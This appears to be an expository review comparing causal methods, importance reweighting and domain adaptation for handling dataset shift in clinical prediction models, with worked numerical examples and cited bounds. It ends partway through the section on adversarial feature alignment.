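# Causal approaches to dataset shift compared with reweighting and domain adaptation

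## Why a prediction model fails at a new site

Dataset shift is a difference between the data people use to build a predictive model and the data they later apply it to. It is a common reason why a model that predicts well at one hospital predicts badly at another, or at the same hospital a few years later. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and epidemiologists have all worked on it, often under different names, and offer both purely statistical corrections and methods that start from the causes behind the data. Here, a site means a place, population or period that produces its own data. The source is the site or sites that supply the training data, and the target is the site where people will use the model.

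Medicine has known the problem for about as long as it has had such models. In 1961 Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City built what Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe as the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. Warner, Toronto and colleagues (1961), in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, wanted an explicit mathematical expression for the reasoning by which a physician reaches a diagnosis, and they tried theirs on congenital heart disease. It was Bayes' theorem with one simplifying assumption, that findings occur independently of each other within a given disease:

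P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

*Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Veasy, Warner and Toronto, 1968) describes a later version that covered 57 findings and 33 diseases. The group based most of its figures for how often a finding accompanies a disease on its own judgement, because published figures were often missing or did not fit its experience. The figures for how common each disease is depended on which patients other doctors referred to the laboratory. The group began with 0.081 for atrial septal defect (a hole between the upper chambers of the heart) and changed it to 0.160 after reviewing its first 637 cases. A patient whose findings gave an even chance of the defect under the first figure would have about a 68% chance under the second, if the other diseases kept their old proportions. Veasy and colleagues warned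 that their figures "could be quite different for another laboratory".

Lasko and colleagues recount that Warner's 1961 model failed on external data. In 1966, Bruce and Yarnall found similar failures among three sites, which they attributed to differences in the conditional probabilities. In 1973, Alvan Feinstein called probabilistic diagnosis fatally flawed because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of disease, and the definitions of the findings varied from place to place. In 1981, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnosis engine from one site's data that would work at others, because large surveys had shown him how much the prevalence and presentation of disease varied. However, he also noted that a model using pooled probabilities from all the sites did much better at each site than a model using another site's probabilities, though not quite as well as one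 using the site's own.

Such differences still occur. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, researchers trained models for children with suspected appendicitis at a hospital in Regensburg and tested them at one in Düsseldorf. Inputs and outcomes were distributed differently in Düsseldorf, and so were missing values, especially for ultrasound findings and neutrophil percentages (a blood count). The models could still predict diagnosis and treatment there, so a measurable shift does not by itself make a model useless.

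Not every failure at a new site comes from a difference between sites. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training set and would do badly on new data from the same hospital. CheXNet, a well-known model for chest X-rays, initially had a data leak because its developers split the data by image instead of by patient, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They fixed the leak, but the model still failed to transfer. Lasko and colleagues argue that many transfer failures come from differences inherent in how clinical data arise, but they know of no experiment that measures how much these differences contribute compared with avoidable mistakes such as overfitting and leaks.

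### How the joint distribution can change

Write X for the inputs of a model and Y for the outcome it predicts. Dataset shift means that P(X, Y) at the source differs from P(X, Y) at the target. One can factor this joint distribution in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The usual types of shift come from asking which factor has changed.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned from younger patients and is then applied to an older population. The model can fail there even if patients with the same characteristics run the same risk at both sites. This is because learning from finite data tends to favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are dense (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, *On Causal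 and Anticausal Learning*, 2012). A straight line may approximate a curved risk quite well between the ages of 30 and 50 and badly at 80. If the source had no 80-year-old patients, its data cannot guarantee accurate predictions for them.

Label shift reverses the roles: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease is more common at the second hospital, say, but looks the same in those who have it. Warner's group met this when it revised its incidence figures. The correct prediction then changes in a known way, by Bayes' theorem:

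P_target(Y|X) ∝ P_source(Y|X) × P_target(Y) / P_source(Y)

Clean cases of dataset shift are rarer than textbooks suggest. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives the example of a deep vein thrombosis model from secondary care that had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care, where fewer patients have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. With a fixed decision threshold, both depend only on P(X|Y), so a change in prevalence alone would not change either. If both fell at the same threshold, the predictor values of ill and healthy patients in primary care must also have differed from those of their counterparts in hospital.

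Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, when the clinical definition of sepsis moved from markers of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to markers of organ dysfunction (Sepsis-3), patients with identical readings could receive different labels. Correcting for such a change with old data requires knowing what form it took.

These categories overlap, and their definitions vary. The formula above shows that label shift also changes P(Y|X), which makes it a kind of concept shift, but one that can be corrected because P(X|Y) stays the same. Some writers use "concept shift" only when P(X) stays constant, while Wan and colleagues call any change in P(X) covariate shift, whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. The meaning of a claim that a method "handles covariate shift" therefore depends on the definition used.

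Several factors can also change together, and Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare they usually do. This can happen when an unrecorded variable U influences both X and Y. If the distribution of U differs between sites, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) may all change, even if everything downstream of U works exactly as before. Wan and colleagues found a version of this problem in research on sleep apnoea. Prediction did not perform equally well in sleep clinic patients and in people from the general population who matched them on every measured characteristic, because nobody had measured everything that leads a doctor to refer a patient to a sleep clinic. A causal graph can include a variable like U, which the two factorisations cannot represent.

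### Causal graphs and the separation rule

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B when A is a direct cause of B, meaning that forcing A to take different values would change the distribution of B with everything else held constant. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets it from its direct causes, written P(variable | its direct causes). The joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms. This is a third way to factor it, and unlike the other two, it follows the order in which the world produces the data.

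Two variables in a causal graph can be associated through a path between them, whichever way the arrows point. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives an example from dermatology. Sunlight damages skin cells, and damaged cells lead to skin cancer, so sunlight is associated with cancer. Once the state of the cells is known, sunlight gives no further information about cancer, because fixing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path. Sunlight also raises vitamin D, so vitamin D levels and cell damage are associated, and fixing their common cause, sunlight, removes that association. Fixing a common effect (a "collider"), or anything downstream of it, instead opens a path that was closed. For example, sunlight and genetic predisposition are independent of each other and both contribute to cell damage, but among people with damaged cells, those who had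 little sun are more likely to have the predisposition.

Two variables are d-separated given a set of variables S when every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S. Variables that are d-separated given S are statistically independent given S.

To bring sites into the picture one adds a shift node, D, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between source and target. It is a label for the site and has no probability distribution of its own. The variables to which it points make up the shift set. (Other names for the same device are selection variable, domain indicator and environment variable.) The rule on which causal methods for dataset shift rely is now short:

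If S d-separates Y from D, then P(Y|S) is the same at source and target.

If a set of features S separates the outcome Y from the site D in the causal graph, then Y is independent of D given S, so P(Y | S, D = source) and P(Y | S, D = target) are equal. Such an S is called a stable feature set, though many papers use "invariant" instead of "stable". A model can still make more errors at the target if more patients there are borderline, even though P(Y | S) is the same. Without separation, P(Y | S) may differ between sites, but the difference can be too small to matter.

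A graph from Butler and colleagues illustrates the rule. Smoking causes lung cancer, which causes weight loss. A wider screening programme at the new site catches cancers earlier, so patients there have lost less weight at diagnosis. The shift node, D, therefore points to weight loss. Its only path to cancer is D → weight loss ← cancer, where weight loss is a collider. The path stays blocked if the model leaves out weight loss, so smoking history is a stable input. Including weight loss opens the path, and the same weight loss then implies a different probability of cancer at each site.

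Small changes to the graph can change which sets of inputs are stable. Suppose the sites also differ in how many people smoke, so that D points to smoking. Conditioning on smoking blocks the path D → smoking → cancer and keeps the model stable. But if an occupational hazard missing from the records influences both smoking and cancer, smoking is a collider on the path D → smoking ← hazard → cancer, and conditioning on it opens that path. No set containing smoking is then stable, and leaving smoking out opens D → smoking → cancer again. The choice of Y also matters. If Y is a recorded diagnosis rather than the disease itself, a site's screening policy plausibly affects it directly. D would then point to Y, and no choice of inputs could separate them.

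Lasko and colleagues would put nearly every recorded variable in a real hospital's shift set, because staff decide which tests to order, when and with what equipment, and these habits differ between hospitals. Removing every unstable variable could therefore leave very little to predict with. They propose keeping the unstable variables but using them only to estimate the underlying causes and effects of disease. A second, shared model then bases its predictions on those estimates.

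### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Even without a full graph, knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X helps predict which shift to expect. Schölkopf and colleagues argue this for the simplest case, one cause and one effect with no unobserved common cause. They assume that P(cause) and the mechanism P(effect | cause) contain no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. They find this plausible for natural mechanisms. For instance, the machinery that splices genetic transcripts may work in much the same way across species whose genomes differ widely.

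When the model predicts an effect from its cause (X → Y), P(Y|X) is the mechanism. If the inputs at the target look different, that is no reason to think the mechanism has changed too, so it is natural to expect covariate shift. In the graph, D points to X, and conditioning on X blocks the path from D to Y.

If the model predicts a cause from its effect, Y → X, the mechanism is P(X|Y). Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. Examples include recognising a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and recognising a disease by its symptoms. When the cause becomes more or less common, P(X|Y) should stay the same while P(Y|X) changes, which is called label shift. In a later retrospective, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that the group had hoped classifiers built on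 causal mechanisms would be robust, then noticed that many existing classifiers took effects as their inputs.

The causal direction between image and label is not always obvious from the subject matter. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was annotated could have changed the annotation. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result for melanoma, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could well change a dermatologist's judgement that the photograph looks suspicious, so predicting that judgement is causal. The two models might therefore need different corrections at a new clinic, even if their input images are the same.

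All this is an expectation, which the 2012 paper acknowledges it does not prove. The paper credits Amos Storkey with describing both cases in 2009, along with cases in which the cause and the mechanism change together, such as when a dataset includes only people who show a common effect of both variables. In an anticausal task, a new scanner changes P(X|Y) without changing prevalence. Butler and colleagues say that a symptom cannot be used to detect a disease if the shift affects how the disease produces that symptom. This is a sensible rule for a model that must stay fixed, but one could learn the new relation from labelled patients at the target site.

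Most clinical models use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs, such as smoking and weight loss in the example above. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers the causal graph cause → Y → effect and finds that covariate shift holds for the two kinds of input together only if the shift node does not point to the effects. Anyone who assumes covariate shift is therefore making a causal assumption, even without drawing a graph.

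### One pattern, several causes

Butler and colleagues open with a fictional case that shows what goes wrong when one skips this step. A sepsis model performs very well at the hospital that developed it but poorly at a second one. Investigators see that the input distribution differs and try importance weighting, a standard correction, but it helps little. They eventually notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would produce different data for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

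Imagine that all the investigators had seen was a higher average heart rate at the second hospital. At least three stories would fit:

| What differs at the second hospital | Where the shift node points | What stays the same | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are older | Age | Risk of sepsis given age and readings | Reweighting, if the model fits older patients poorly |
| Sepsis is more common at every age | Sepsis | Readings given sepsis and age | Correcting the predictions for the new rate of sepsis |
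| The monitors read too high | Recorded readings | Relation between sepsis and the patient's true heart rate | Calibrating the readings |

If the new monitors read five beats per minute too high, a recorded 110 stands for a true 105, and the model assigns the patient the risk that belongs to 110. Weighting changes how much each training patient counts, but not the reading or outcome that the first hospital recorded, so a 110 in the training data still means a true 110. Subtracting five from the new hospital's readings removes the error. The investigators cannot tell from the average heart rate alone which row of the table they are in. Someone has to check the monitors, or at least know that the hospitals bought different ones.

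### What the modeller has from the target

The choice of remedy also depends on what data are available from the target site. Sometimes there are none, as when a developer wants a model to work at hospitals that have not yet signed up for it. Training for this situation is called domain generalisation, and it must rely on source data and knowledge of how sites differ.

A hospital may instead provide unlabelled data, such as patient records without confirmed diagnoses. These records show how P(X) has changed, but the heart-rate example shows that knowing this may not help much. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that in a causal task P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). If so, no number of unlabelled records will show whether P(Y|X) has changed.

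With a small labelled sample from the target site, the modeller can check P(Y|X) directly, but the sample usually includes too few patients to train a good model on its own. Butler and colleagues note that privacy law, computing costs or a lack of local staff can rule out using target data even where they exist.

There are three competing approaches to these situations. Reweighting gives each training example an importance weight, the ratio of its probability at the target site to its probability at the source site. This requires at least the target's inputs or its outcome rate. Domain adaptation uses target data to align the features of the two sites or to update the model. Causal methods predict using only relationships that are expected to stay the same, based on a graph or a comparison of several source sites. In principle, they can start without target data.

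## Reweighting the training data

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, but not the examples themselves or the learning algorithm. Suppose that 80% of patients at the source hospital are under 60, compared with 20% at the target hospital. Dividing each age group's share at the target by its share at the source gives the importance weights, which are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for younger patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for older ones. With these weights, the source data has the target's age mix. Many learning algorithms, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks, accept such weights without modification, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021). The main task is therefore to find the right weights.

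### Why weighting works under covariate shift

Write p for probabilities at the source and q for probabilities at the target. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the outcome turns out to be y, and the risk of a model is its average loss over a population. Pooled training looks for a model with low risk at the source, whereas the new hospital needs low risk at the target. Under covariate shift, where q(y|x) = p(y|x), two lines connect them:

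target risk = Σ q(x) p(y|x) L(f(x), y)

= Σ p(x) p(y|x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(f(x), y) = source average of w(x) L(f(x), y)

The sums run over all values of x and y, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. The first line uses the covariate-shift assumption. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires overlapping support: every input that occurs at the target must have a nonzero probability of occurring at the source.

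Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed training models with these weights. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, restate his main result. As the source sample grows, weighted training converges on the model with the lowest risk at the target among those the algorithm can choose from, even if none of them is exactly right. Pooled training lacks this guarantee. The argument holds for any loss function. It assumes covariate shift and overlap, but doesn't require a causal graph or any outcomes from the target.

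### Estimating the weights

In practice w(x) is unknown, but a sample of inputs from each site is enough to estimate it. Most methods estimate the ratio directly, because estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and then dividing has two problems, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes. The amount of data needed to estimate a density grows very quickly with the number of input variables, and division magnifies errors wherever the source density is close to zero. For example, if the true source density at some point is 0.010 and the estimate is 0.005, the estimated weight there is twice what it should be.

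One popular method uses a classifier that tells source records from target records. The analyst mixes the two samples, labels each record with its site, and trains the classifier to predict that label. If η(x) is the predicted probability that a record with inputs x comes from the target, Bayes' theorem gives

w(x) = (number of source records / number of target records) × η(x) / (1 − η(x))

With 900 source records and 100 target records, a patient with η = 0.10 gets a weight of 9 × 0.10/0.90 = 1, because 0.10 is the target sample's share of all the records. A patient with η = 0.25 gets a weight of 3. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found two groups that had used this approach for clinical prediction models. One group, Gao and colleagues, estimated the odds with penalised logistic regression and with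 random forests, then fitted the clinical model with those odds as weights.

The weights are accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, a quarter of the records given a probability of 0.25 come from the target. Ranking the records correctly is not enough. Errors matter most when η is near 1. In the example above, raising η from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 441 to 891. *KMM-CP* (2026) cites this sensitivity, and the erratic weights that result when the sites overlap little, as reasons to use kernel mean matching instead.

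Kernel mean matching skips the classifier and chooses the weights themselves. Weights that gave the source sample the same average age as the target would be a crude version. A kernel K(x, x′), a measure of how similar two patients are, extends the idea from one average to a very large set of them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, write the problem as minimising

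½ Σ w_i w_j K(x_i, x_j) − Σ w_i κ_i

where the sums run over source patients and κ_i measures how much source patient i resembles the target sample as a whole. The second term favours source patients who resemble many target patients. The first discourages piling weight onto source patients who resemble each other. The analyst also sets an upper limit on each weight and keeps their average close to 1.

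Least-squares importance fitting, which Lu and colleagues also describe, fits a function g(x) to the ratio w(x) by minimising the source average of (g(x) − w(x))². This can be done without knowing w(x). Expanding the square gives a term in g(x)w(x), whose source average equals the target average of g(x), by the same step as in the derivation above. The w(x)² term does not depend on g, so it can be dropped. The method therefore minimises half the source average of g(x)², minus the target average of g(x), and both averages can be computed from samples.

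The same weights also help in choosing between models. Ordinary cross-validation trains on part of the source data and measures the error on the rest, so it estimates the error at the source. Sugiyama and colleagues weight each held-out error by w(x) and prove that the result is an almost unbiased estimate of the error at the target. They needed this estimate to tune a compromise between weighted and unweighted training, in which each weight is raised to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting).

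They tested this on a toy problem, fitting a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve, with source inputs centred on 1 and target inputs centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing λ by ordinary cross-validation gave an average target error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 obtained by choosing λ with the test data. The true densities were known in this experiment. Estimated densities gave very similar results, but densities are about as easy to estimate as they can be when there is only one input.

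### Weighting for label shift

Under label shift, the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) depends only on the outcome, so it requires one number per class instead of a function of all the inputs. The target data contain no outcomes, so q(y) cannot be calculated directly. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) solve this with a classifier that already predicts the outcome. In their example, a pneumonia model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% one week in January. The model has not changed, so the patients must have, and the task is to estimate how common pneumonia is now.

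The key step is that a change in prevalence alone does not alter a classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so both carry over from source to target. Suppose that half the source patients are ill, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 45% of patients at the source but only 24% at the target. If π is the prevalence at the target, then

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so 0.7π = 0.14 and π = 0.20

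The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for ill patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for healthy ones. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, one for each class the classifier can predict. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier with the weights. Dockès and colleagues note that one can also keep the model unchanged and adjust its predicted probabilities by Bayes' rule. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% at the source has odds of 1. At the target, the odds become 1 × 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, which is a risk of 20%.

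The classifier may be biased or badly calibrated, but it has to separate the classes to some extent. The calculation above divides by 0.7, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it multiplies any error in the proportion flagged by about 1.4. With 1,000 target patients and known sensitivity and specificity, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2 percentage points. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.5, the calculation would divide by 0.05, and the standard error would be about 32 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove also grows as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes. The estimate for a rare class can also be negative. If the classifier had flagged 8% of target patients, fewer than the 10% it would flag if everyone were healthy, the estimated prevalence would be −3%. The method sets the weight to zero in such cases.

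In tests on images of handwritten digits, this method estimated the weights more accurately than a version of kernel mean matching adapted to label shift, which became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples. The researchers created the label shift by resampling the classes, so the assumption was true by construction. They warn that the correction can make a classifier worse when no shift has occurred, and suggest first testing whether the proportion flagged has changed. *Learning under Target Shift* extends weighted training under label shift to regression, using an estimator that can be seen as a structured variant of kernel mean matching.

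Treating the same numbers as covariate shift, with the classifier's flag as the only input, gives a different prevalence. At the source, 89% of flagged patients and 18% of unflagged patients were ill. If those risks are the same at the target, the prevalence there is 0.24 × 0.89 + 0.76 × 0.18, or about 35%. A 24% flag rate is therefore compatible with a prevalence of 20% or 35%, depending on which conditional distribution stayed the same.

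### What weighting costs

Weighted training is right on average, but a few examples with large weights can dominate it. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the mean squared weight, where the weights average 1. It is roughly the number of unweighted target examples that would estimate the risk equally precisely. In the age example, the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so 1,000 source patients give an effective sample size of about 308.

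For a continuous input, the loss can be much larger. If the input is normally distributed with variance 1 at both sites, and its mean is 0 at the source and t at the target, the weight is w(x) = exp(tx − t²/2). The source average of w² equals the target average of w, which is exp(t²).

| Shift in the mean, t (standard deviations) | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Source examples above the target mean |
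|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 779 | 309 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 | 159 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 105 | 67 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 | 23 |

The last column shows why the effective size falls so fast. At t = 2, only about 23 of the 1,000 source patients lie above the target mean, and they have to represent half of the target's patients. Small shifts in many inputs can also reduce the effective size sharply. The mean squared weights of independent inputs multiply, so if ten inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, 1,000 examples have an effective size of about 82.

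Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the mean squared weight, which they write as d₂, also governs how far the weighted training error can mislead. Take a single fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, m source examples and weights no larger than M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target risk ≤ weighted training error + 2M log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ)/m)

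The square root contains d₂/m, the reciprocal of the effective sample size. For the age example, with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the target risk is at most 0.15 above the weighted training error. With no shift and no weights, the limit on this gap would be 0.08. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound with d₂ − 1 in place of d₂, so the dependence on d₂ is not merely the result of a loose upper bound.

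This bound does not cover the normal distributions in the table, whose weights have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues prove another bound that requires only that d₂ be finite, but its gap shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, so halving it takes roughly six times as many examples instead of four. If both distributions are normal, d₂ is finite only when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In their simulation with a source spread of 0.3 times the target's, weighted training still had an error close to 50%, no better than chance, after 5,000 examples. With a spread of 0.75 times the target's, it learned fairly quickly. A source population that varies too little can therefore be worse than one with the wrong mean.

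The remedies all accept some bias in exchange for steadier weights. One can raise the weights to a power below 1, as Sugiyama and colleagues do, or cap them at some maximum. A cap reduces the influence of exactly those patients who are rare at the source and common at the target, the ones weighting is supposed to bring in, and Cortes and colleagues caution that capping does not always improve performance. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) instead estimates a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of target and source:

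φ(x) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α)

φ can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, a weight of 1 stays at 1 and a weight of 100 becomes 9.2. Because φ is bounded, it is easier to estimate, and one can then solve the formula for w to recover the ordinary weight. However, when φ is near its maximum, a small error in φ produces a large error in w. If the estimate of φ is 9.5 instead of 9.2, an error of under 4%, the recovered weight is 171 instead of 100.

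### Flexible models gain little from weights

Whether reweighting is worth its drawbacks depends on the model. Suppose the risk of a disease is 10% in patients under 60 and 40% in older patients at both hospitals. Without weights, a model that predicts one number for everybody predicts 16%, the source average. With the weights 0.25 and 4, it predicts 34%, which is the target average and the best such a model can do there. A model with a separate prediction for each age group predicts 10% and 40% with or without the weights, because everyone in a group has the same weight.

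The crude model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X). It must therefore be wrong at some values of x, and the weights determine where. A well-specified model can reproduce the true P(Y|X), and *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why weighting then doesn't change the best fit under maximum likelihood. The true P(Y|X) gives the lowest expected loss at every value of x, so it also gives the lowest average loss however the values are weighted. With enough data, pooled training finds it without weights, and weighting only adds variance.

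Dockès and colleagues saw both effects when they predicted which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. They trained models on 90,000 participants and tested them on 9,000 whose age distribution could differ. Weighting reduced the accuracy a linear model lost when the ages shifted, but it made gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees, less accurate. Gradient boosting beat the linear model with or without a shift in age, so the most accurate choice was gradient boosting without weights. Dockès and colleagues still see a role for weighting because biomedical researchers often prefer simple models, which are easier to interpret and audit. They recommend including the unweighted model as a baseline in any test on target data.

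### Weighting in deep networks

Deep neural networks are an extreme case of flexibility, since many can fit their training data perfectly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Weights used to correct for label shift also helped early in training, but the benefit then faded.

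One suggested explanation is based on a theorem about linear models. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident, until only the examples nearest the boundary between the classes still matter. The boundary's final position then depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Mislabelling 5% of the training images did not restore the effect of the weights, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

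L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, clearly changed the predictions. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually stop after three or four. The weights still affect a model stopped that early, but the size of the effect depends on when training stops, which has nothing to do with the difference between the sites. All these experiments weighted examples by class, so they are weaker evidence about weights that vary with the inputs.

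Later work has mostly explained the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal theory of it based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training is finite, the weights can still affect how well a network generalises, through the margin between the classes and by balancing source against target. A small replication project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), repeated the experiments on toy data and photographs and again found that the effect of the weights dissipates.

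Lu and colleagues raise the separate problem that the weights are hard to estimate for complex inputs such as images, and that any error in them directly affects the training that follows. They propose estimating the weights and the predictor together, or alternating between the two, so that the weight estimates can be based on what the network has learned.

Other recent research uses the weights after training. *KMM-CP* and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) apply them in conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to give each prediction a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The weights correct the held-out data for covariate shift. Byrd and Lipton's finding does not apply to this method or to adjusting predicted probabilities for label shift by Bayes' rule, because neither uses the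 weights to fit the network. Both methods still perform worse if the weights are wrong or a few are very large.

### Missing support and concept shift

Reweighting cannot make up for patients who are absent from the source. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure model trained only on men. The formula would give women an infinite weight, but the training data contain no women to weight. If half of the target's patients are women, the correct weights for the men average 0.5 instead of 1, which could serve as a warning. Analysts will miss this warning if they rescale the weights to average 1, as many do. Kernel mean matching also obscures it by keeping the average close to 1 from the start. The weighted data then look complete even though they describe only half of the target population. Similarly, correcting for label shift requires that every outcome that occurs at the target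 also occurs at the source.

Weighting also fails under concept shift, because it doesn't change the risk within a group whose members all get the same weight. Suppose the risk for patients over 60 is 40% in the source data but 60% at the target. Giving all the older source patients a weight of four, or any other number, still leaves 40% of them ill.

Label-shift weights fail in a similar way when the disease looks different at the target. In the earlier example, if patients at the target came to hospital sooner, with milder symptoms, the sensitivity there might be 0.6 instead of 0.8. A true prevalence of 28% would then produce the same 24% of patients flagged (0.6 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.24), and the method would still estimate 20%. Lipton and colleagues think label shift may still be a good approximation when an unrecorded common cause of X and Y prevents it from holding exactly.

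In principle, weights can correct even for concept shift if they depend on both inputs and outcome, w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y). If the risk for older patients rises from 40% to 60%, those who fell ill should count 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 6 times and those who stayed well 4 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 2.7 times. But the target's inputs alone are not enough to calculate these weights. Lu and colleagues consider validation data from the target essential in this situation, and the data must include outcomes to calculate these weights.

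## Domain adaptation: aligning and updating

A new scanner may produce images so bright that the source data contain no comparable images to reweight. A radiologist would probably still read the new images easily because the anatomy is the same. Domain adaptation tries to make a model equally robust to such changes.

### Why aligned features might transfer

The features are Z = g(X), where the function g computes them from the raw inputs X. In a neural network, g is usually everything except the last layer or two. If P(Z) and P(Y|Z) are both the same at source and target, so is P(Z, Y), and any model that predicts Y from Z has the same error rate at both sites. Unlabelled data are enough to compare P(Z) between sites, so one can train g until the difference is small. One then hopes that P(Y|Z) matches as well. This is reasonable in the scanner example because brightness differs between the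 two sets of images but is unrelated to disease, so features that don't depend on it should have the same relationship to disease at both hospitals.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained at the source will do well at the target. The standard answer is a bound that Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, trace back to the group's earlier work. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it holds for every model h in the class from which the algorithm chooses:

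target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ*

The source error is the share of source patients that h misclassifies. The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree at the source and how often they disagree at the target. (The distance is usually defined as twice this d, and the formula then uses half of it.) The joint error λ* is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

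To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ*. If h is wrong about a target patient, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree at the target. That rate exceeds the rate at the source by at most d. At the source, the models disagree only when one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of the two models' source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

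Labelled source data give the source error, and unlabelled data give an estimate of d through a site classifier like the one used to estimate importance weights. If the best site classifier is right about 50% of an equal mixture of source and target records, d is 0, and if it is right about 75%, d is 0.5. But λ* depends on outcomes at the target, which unlabelled data do not contain. As *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) explains, alignment methods try to minimise the source error and d, which is enough only if λ* is small. Even if λ* is small for the raw inputs, it can grow when g changes the features.

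### How alignment works

Adversarial alignment trains the features against a site classifier. The network in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) has three parts: a feature extractor, an outcome predictor and a site classifier, both of which take the extracted features as input. Each training step uses labelled source records and unlabelled target records. The extractor computes features for all of them. The outcome predictor's errors on the source records give a loss L_y, and the site classifier's errors on all the records give a loss L_d. The outcome predictor then adjusts its parameters to reduce L_y, and the site classifier adjusts its own to reduce L_d. The extractor adjusts its parameters to reduce

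L_y − α L_d

where α sets the strength of the alignment. It therefore keeps information that helps to predict the outcome and removes information that reveals the site.

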